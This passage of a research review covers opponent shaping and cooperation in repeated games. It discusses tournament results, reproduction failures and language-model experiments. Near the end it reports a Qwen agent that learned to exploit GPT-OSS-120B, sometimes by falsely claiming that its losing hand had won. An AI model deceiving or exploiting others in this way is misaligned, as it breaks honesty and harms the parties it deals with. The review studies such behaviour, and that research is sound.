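M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners. In Chicken, a naive learner facing a co-player that always goes straight learns to swerve, because swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0. By going straight, M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 per round against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4. When they played each other, they mostly crashed, and M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26.

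DUOS did not swerve against them either and earned only about 0.1 against each, while the naive learner earned 0.98 by swerving. When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on Chicken itself, it learned to swerve against M-FOS and also earned 0.98. In a tournament without SHAPER, this raised its overall score from 1.81 to 2.11 but lowered its rank from first to third, because the methods it swerved against gained more than it did.

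Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crash because training only against naive learners teaches them mainly to exploit. The results for POLA-OM fit this explanation. POLA-OM is not trained before the tournament, but it treats its co-player as a naive learner, and it also crashed against M-FOS and SHAPER. Training M-FOS on Chicken with its self-play schedule would test this explanation more directly.

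Scores for methods playing copies of themselves show that the same training has different effects in different games. In each column, the best entrant gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| LOLA-OM | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 | – |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
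| COALA-PG (rebuilt) | 0.09 | – | – | – |
| POLA-OM | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.78 | – |
| Naive learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| M-FOS-H | 0.00 | – | – | – |

SHAPER and M-FOS did worst in Chicken and best in Stag Hunt when paired with copies of themselves. In Chicken, an agent gets the most from a naive learner by forcing it to swerve, but two agents that insist on going straight crash. In Stag Hunt, an agent gets the most by leading the learner to hunt stag, and two agents that insist on stag do well together. Training against naive learners can therefore produce agents that do well or badly together, depending on whether the strategy that works on a naive learner also works when both players use it.

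These scores are relative, so a high score can still correspond to a low reward. In Coin Game, a score of 1.00 for DUOS corresponds to a reward of only about 0.014 per step.

### Whose reward does the agent maximise?

When two copies of DUOS met in training, each received the average of their rewards rather than its own reward. Cooperating raises this average from 2.5 to 3 if the co-player cooperates, and from 1 to 2.5 if the co-player defects. An agent that receives the average therefore always does better by cooperating and no longer faces a dilemma.

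Averaging is a reasonable way to find the learning rule that would earn the most if both players used it. A self-interested agent faces a different problem, because it can change only its own rule. For instance, always cooperating solves the first problem but lets a co-player exploit the agent by switching to defection.

M-FOS agents learned to cooperate in this game without shared reward when they moved gradually to self-play, so shared reward is not necessary for cooperation. But those agents could see each other's policies, while DUOS has to rely on the moves it observes. Training each copy of DUOS on only its own reward would show how much of its cooperation depends on averaging the copies' rewards.

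### Methods that failed to reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tested, where they could, whether their versions of the other methods matched published results. In nearly every case they set the pass mark in advance. Two methods failed and were excluded. LOQA and Advantage Alignment both shape a co-player by estimating the value it assigns to its moves.

Lee and colleagues reproduced LOQA's published result in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Passing required two successes in three runs. A method that works 60% of the time would fail that test about 35% of the time, so the one-in-three result alone is weak evidence against LOQA. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it because its developers had not released code for their prisoner's dilemma experiment, and had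 to guess the payoffs because its paper does not list them.

Other methods passed only with particular code or settings. Reciprocator succeeded in all eight runs with its released code but in none of eight with the formula printed in its paper. In matching pennies, M-FOS earned 0.13 per round with the learning rate in its paper and 0.19 with the rate in the released code, which is ten times higher. The published figure is 0.20. SHAPER fell slightly short of its pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lee and colleagues entered it anyway and flagged the result.

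Lee and colleagues' rebuilt COALA-PG failed to cooperate when trained in a mixed pool, so they entered the tournament with a version trained only to shape naive learners. This version came last, earning only 2.02 against the tournament's naive learner. That learner follows its exact gradient, whereas the naive learners in training updated from 16 sampled games. The result is therefore weak evidence about COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed pool.

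### What it means to "reach cooperation" after a search

Even a seemingly technical setting can change the outcome. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* describes simulations of 2,500 agents, each following the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. Each agent adjusts two probabilities, that of cooperating after its co-player cooperates and that of cooperating after its co-player defects. As with the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates gives up half of what the other player gains.

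When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they learned to return cooperation almost always and to forgive nearly half of all defections. In both cases, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. Cooperation could then recover only if enough agents still reliably returned it. With varied learning rates, the slow learners still did, because their policies had barely changed since the start.

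Researchers usually choose such settings by trying many combinations. If agents learn to cooperate after a search like this, the result shows that self-interested agents can do so under at least one combination, but not that they usually would under settings nobody had tuned for cooperation.

The search can also favour cooperation indirectly. The learning agents in a pool normally share the same settings. If researchers keep the settings with the highest average reward, they will tend to pick ones that lead to cooperation, because agents that cooperate with each other earn more. Each agent still trains on its own reward, but the choice of settings depends on everyone's, much like the averaged reward in DUOS. If separate developers each tuned their own agent for its own reward, they might choose settings that make it better at exploiting the others.

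Searches can also pick the wrong settings when they use few seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this for agents that learn alone. It found the best settings from 250 runs of each combination, then simulated researchers who chose from only three runs of each and measured how far the true performance of their choice fell short of the best. The expected error grows with the number of combinations and shrinks with the number of seeds.

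Meulemans and colleagues tried each combination of settings with three seeds, then tested the chosen settings on five new seeds. This avoids the selection bias described earlier, although the search may still have missed better settings. Weis and colleagues tuned A2C separately for each experiment but used the same value of β for PPI throughout, so their results are a poor basis for judging which method cooperates more reliably.

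Small differences between methods are hard to detect with few training runs. *Position* (2024) finds that reliably identifying the best reinforcement learning algorithm for a task can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. The tournament used five training seeds for DUOS and three for SHAPER, so close rankings, such as second to fourth place in the prisoner's dilemma, may change with more seeds.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that rankings of methods can also change with the settings and the length of training. It recommends tuning methods in one set of environments and comparing them in another. For repeated games, researchers could tune on some payoff tables and co-players and test on others. DUOS partly met this standard by applying a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken and Stag Hunt.

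Claims that agents fail to cooperate also need a search over settings, because a different setting might have worked. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs such a search for agents that share one Q-learning network. It varies the network's size, its memory of past experience, the discount factor, the loss function and the optimiser, and averages the results over 30 seeds. None of these changes restored high cooperation when the agents explored a lot. Weis and colleagues list A2C settings for each step of their main argument but none specifically for the ablations that ended in defection. A similar search on those ablations would show whether other settings let learning agents cooperate without fixed policies in the pool.

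## Do the same patterns appear in richer games and in language models?

Some of the same patterns appear in both. In richer games, learning-aware agents can still take advantage of naive learners and cooperate with each other. Language models trained only for their own reward tend to become selfish, and one language model can learn to exploit another that is also learning. But almost none of these experiments test whether extortion on both sides causes cooperation.

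### Cleaning a shared river

Meulemans and colleagues tested their learning rule, COALA-PG, in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game about a shared resource. The players move around a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other, and earn 1 for each apple they pick. At every time step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35, and an apple grows with probability

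**1 − min(1, P/3)**

where *P* is the number of dirt patches. An apple grows at every step if the river is clean, but none grow if it has three or more patches. The game starts with three patches and no apples, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans.

A player removes a patch of dirt by moving onto it. This earns nothing directly but makes apples grow faster for both players, so each does best if the other cleans. Together they have to remove about one patch every three steps to stop the dirt from building up. A player can also "zap" the other player from up to two cells away, which has a 90% chance of freezing them for five steps. A frozen player can neither clean nor pick apples.

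Agents trained only against naive learners earned more with COALA-PG than with M-FOS or the batch-unaware estimator. The naive learners zapped the COALA-PG agents less and did considerably more of the cleaning than those agents did. As a result, the river was cleaner and more apples grew. The naive learners also earned more than they did against agents trained with the other two methods.

This looks more like extortion than like the exploitation by M-FOS and DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, which left naive learners worse off than mutual defection would have, as extortion does not. But the experiment does not show that cleaning so much was the naive learners' best reply; they might have earned even more by cleaning less.

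In a mixed pool, three learning-aware agents met naive learners 75% of the time and each other the rest. Across five seeds, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained with the other two methods did. They also shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less as training went on.

This matches the prisoner's dilemma results, but it is a weaker test of what causes the cooperation. Naive learners would have taken too long to learn this game from scratch, so each one started as a copy of a learning-aware agent and then learned for only five episodes. It therefore began with any reciprocity that agent had already learned, much as LOLA's simulated learners start from the co-player's current policy. The main CleanUp-lite results also don't include a pool without naive learners, and comparison with such a pool is what linked naive learners to cooperation in the prisoner's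 dilemma.

### When players disagree about what is fair

With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives the players both the highest total and equal shares. Maximising the total can conflict with equalising the shares if the players differ. Suppose one player's cooperation gave the other 4 instead of 2. If both always cooperated, the player receiving 4 would earn 3 per round and the other would earn 1. If the player who gives 4 cooperated in only 60% of rounds, each would average 1.4, but their total would fall from 4 to 2.8.

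Under mutual extortion, both players gain by cooperating more as long as each rewards the other's cooperation strongly enough. This takes them towards payoffs of 3 and 1, so they would not necessarily reach the equal split.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, where the players prefer different ones. In one game, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Letting a shared coin toss decide gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another common standard of fairness.

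In one experiment, pairs of LOLA agents trained separately and then swapped partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with their new partners too. In the concert game, different pairs had settled on different concerts, so many of the new pairs failed to coordinate. Neither player gains when they choose different concerts, so defection or extortion did not cause these failures.

Agents that played a form of tit for tat, each with a built-in standard of fairness, also did worse with new partners, slightly if the partner used the same standard and much worse if it used a different one. In a version of Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished the partner.

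Stastny and colleagues then gave agents several standards and let them switch when a co-player seemed to be using another one. Coordination failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up accepting an inflexible co-player's terms. As with extortion, insisting on better terms succeeds when the co-player adapts but fails when both players insist.

### Companies, investors and climate risk

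Later work applied shaping to a game in which players have different roles. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used a simulation called InvestESG, which has five companies and three investors by default and runs for 100 years. Each year, the companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and the investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each kind of extreme weather event in year *t* is

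**P = μt / (1 + λU) + P₀**

where *U* is the total the companies have spent so far, λ is how effective that spending is, μ is how fast the risk grows without it, and P₀ is the initial risk. Spending by one company protects all of them.

This is a social dilemma only for some values of λ. If λ is very low, the spending isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if λ is high enough, a company gains by paying on its own. Duque and colleagues proved for a simplified version that a dilemma exists in between. In the full simulation with its default settings, even investors that cared almost only about companies' environmental record barely changed the outcome, so Duque and colleagues made spending 70 times as effective.

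They then compared PPO with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that replaces an agent's advantage *A* at time *t* with

**A + βγ · (sum of the agent's discounted past advantages) · (sum of the other agents' current advantages)**

The extra term makes an agent more likely to choose moves that benefit the other agents if it has recently done better than expected, and less likely if it has done worse. The agent therefore learns something like reciprocity, and β sets how strong it is.

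Agents trained with Advantage Alignment accumulated more total wealth than PPO agents, and capital was spread more evenly across companies. The PPO agents spent more on limiting climate change, even though selfish agents in a social dilemma are expected to spend too little on the common good. Final climate risk was about the same with both methods, so Advantage Alignment seems to have helped mainly by reducing waste and improving the timing of spending, not by getting companies to contribute more.

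The agents being compared also differed in more than their learning rule. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one network and all investors shared another, while the PPO agents did not share networks. Duque and colleagues used the arrangement that worked better for each method. Companies that share a network can't each learn a different standard of fairness, as separately trained agents can.

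They explain the method's success by the critic's early errors rather than by extortion. Early in training, the critic tends to underestimate the returns of a policy that keeps improving, so past advantages are positive on average. The extra term then works much like a reward for the other agents' gains. This effect fades as the critic's estimates catch up.

### One language model exploiting another

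Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used PPO to train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to play repeated games. One copy, the naive learner, received the rules and the previous round as input, and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and maximised its total reward over all five. Its input also included how often each outcome had occurred so far.

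In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
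| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's payoff of 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma is too high for extortion. A fixed extorter must leave its co-player a payoff of more than 1 per round, so it has to cooperate in more than a third of rounds, which keeps its own payoff below 3.67. The rewards in the table imply that the shaper cooperated in only about 3% of rounds, while its co-player cooperated in nearly all.

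The shaper may have used extortion earlier in training. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the naive learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The naive learner did not go back to defecting, even though defecting would have earned it more.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information was responsible. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode, and both still ended up defecting. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was also a tenth of the naive learner's, and the naive learner with the extra information kept the higher rate. The test therefore does not separate the effects of slower learning and the longer objective.

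The results in the other games are not extortion either. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so cooperation produces no gains to divide. In Chicken, the shaper forced its co-player to swerve, but swerving is already the best reply to a player who goes straight.

Shaping also led to cooperation. In Stag Hunt, 90% of the pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, but with a shaper every pair learned to hunt stag. For the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. That was more than the 4 it would get by defecting against a cooperator, so the shaper no longer faced a dilemma. This result shows that a model that benefits from cooperation can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but it does not show that two selfish models would learn to cooperate with each other.

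### What ordinary training does to cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, with each player maximising its own reward. They used a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average return of other games with the same random conditions. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B, all the models cooperated to some extent at first but learned to defect.

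The same thing happened in games where players divide items that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a rock, paper, scissors hand and knows only its own. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

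If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player who values the coins less claims nothing, the other gets 100 and the average rises to 50. Each player has the higher value half the time, so giving all the coins to whoever values them more is the most efficient way to share them and is also fair in the long run.

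In this game, the player with the lower value cooperates by giving up 5 so that the other can gain 50, a far better ratio than in the prisoner's dilemma. Players trained with GRPO honestly told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and trained Qwen 2.5 7B with eight seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played much like tit for tat. The next table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split, where "summed rewards" means GRPO trained each agent on the total of both players' rewards.

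| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | GRPO | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | GRPO | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | GRPO | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but selfish agents easily exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents lost much less to selfish agents. They averaged 41.6 with each other, but two of the eight seeds ended in selfish play. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46.

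To see whether a selfish learner could exploit these agents, Piche and colleagues froze them and trained new agents against them with GRPO. The new agents learned to cooperate, which suggests that cooperation was their best reply. Extortion also requires the frozen agent to get the larger share of the gains, and there is no sign that it did, so the result is better evidence of reciprocity than of extortion.

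GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was easier to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of this model set to low reasoning effort. The agent learned to take more of the coins, sometimes by falsely claiming that its losing hand had won. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. These results show exploitation through deception, but they do not show that the agent rewarded its co-player for cooperating.

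Advantage Alignment also warrants caution. Its training requires the co-player's advantages, which separately trained agents would not normally share. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably prevented selfish play, so they selected the settings partly for cooperation. With the same settings, all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce the method's earlier prisoner's dilemma result with small networks.

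### Models trained on a shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. The agents all used the same weights and received the same reward for the group's result. Throughout training, the researchers tested how the model behaved in games it had not trained on.

One was a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. The table shows the average contribution when players could not punish each other.

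| Training step | Share of money contributed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

Players contributed generously in the first round at every stage of training, but later in training they contributed less as each game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

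In an eight-player Stag Hunt, the hunt succeeded only if at least six players chose stag. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of hunting hare more often but did not become more openly self-interested. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation became more conditional. It lasted when players could enforce it or when it benefited them within the game, but declined when it depended on trust.

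These tests show changes in cooperation, not extortion. Because all agents in an organisation received the same reward, none could gain at another's expense during training. The checkpoints all come from one model, so another training run might not show the same fall and partial recovery.

### Which results test mutual extortion?

A direct test would first train agents to extort a co-player that adapts and then train those agents against each other on their own rewards. None of these experiments did both.

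| Experiment | What it shows | Does it test mutual extortion? |
|---|---|---|
| CleanUp-lite | Likely extortion of naive learners, and cooperation between learning-aware agents | Partly |
| Concert game | Failure to agree on how to cooperate | No |
| InvestESG | Greater wealth from better-coordinated spending | No |
| Gemma shaper | Exploitation beyond extortion, and cooperation in some games | No, because shapers never met |
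| Qwen agents | Loss of cooperation with GRPO, and reciprocity with Advantage Alignment | No |
| Avalon-M1 | Cooperation that depends more on enforcement | No |

The Qwen agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B resembles the exploiters that Weis and colleagues later trained against each other, but Piche and colleagues do not report doing the same.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen agents without the Advantage Alignment term and, in half the games, drew the co-player from a store of the agent's earlier versions. This setup resembles the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues, but all three seeds still ended in selfish play. The two results are compatible, because earlier versions of one agent are probably much less varied than random fixed policies. The Qwen games also lasted only ten rounds instead of 100, which gave the agents less time to identify and influence a co-player.
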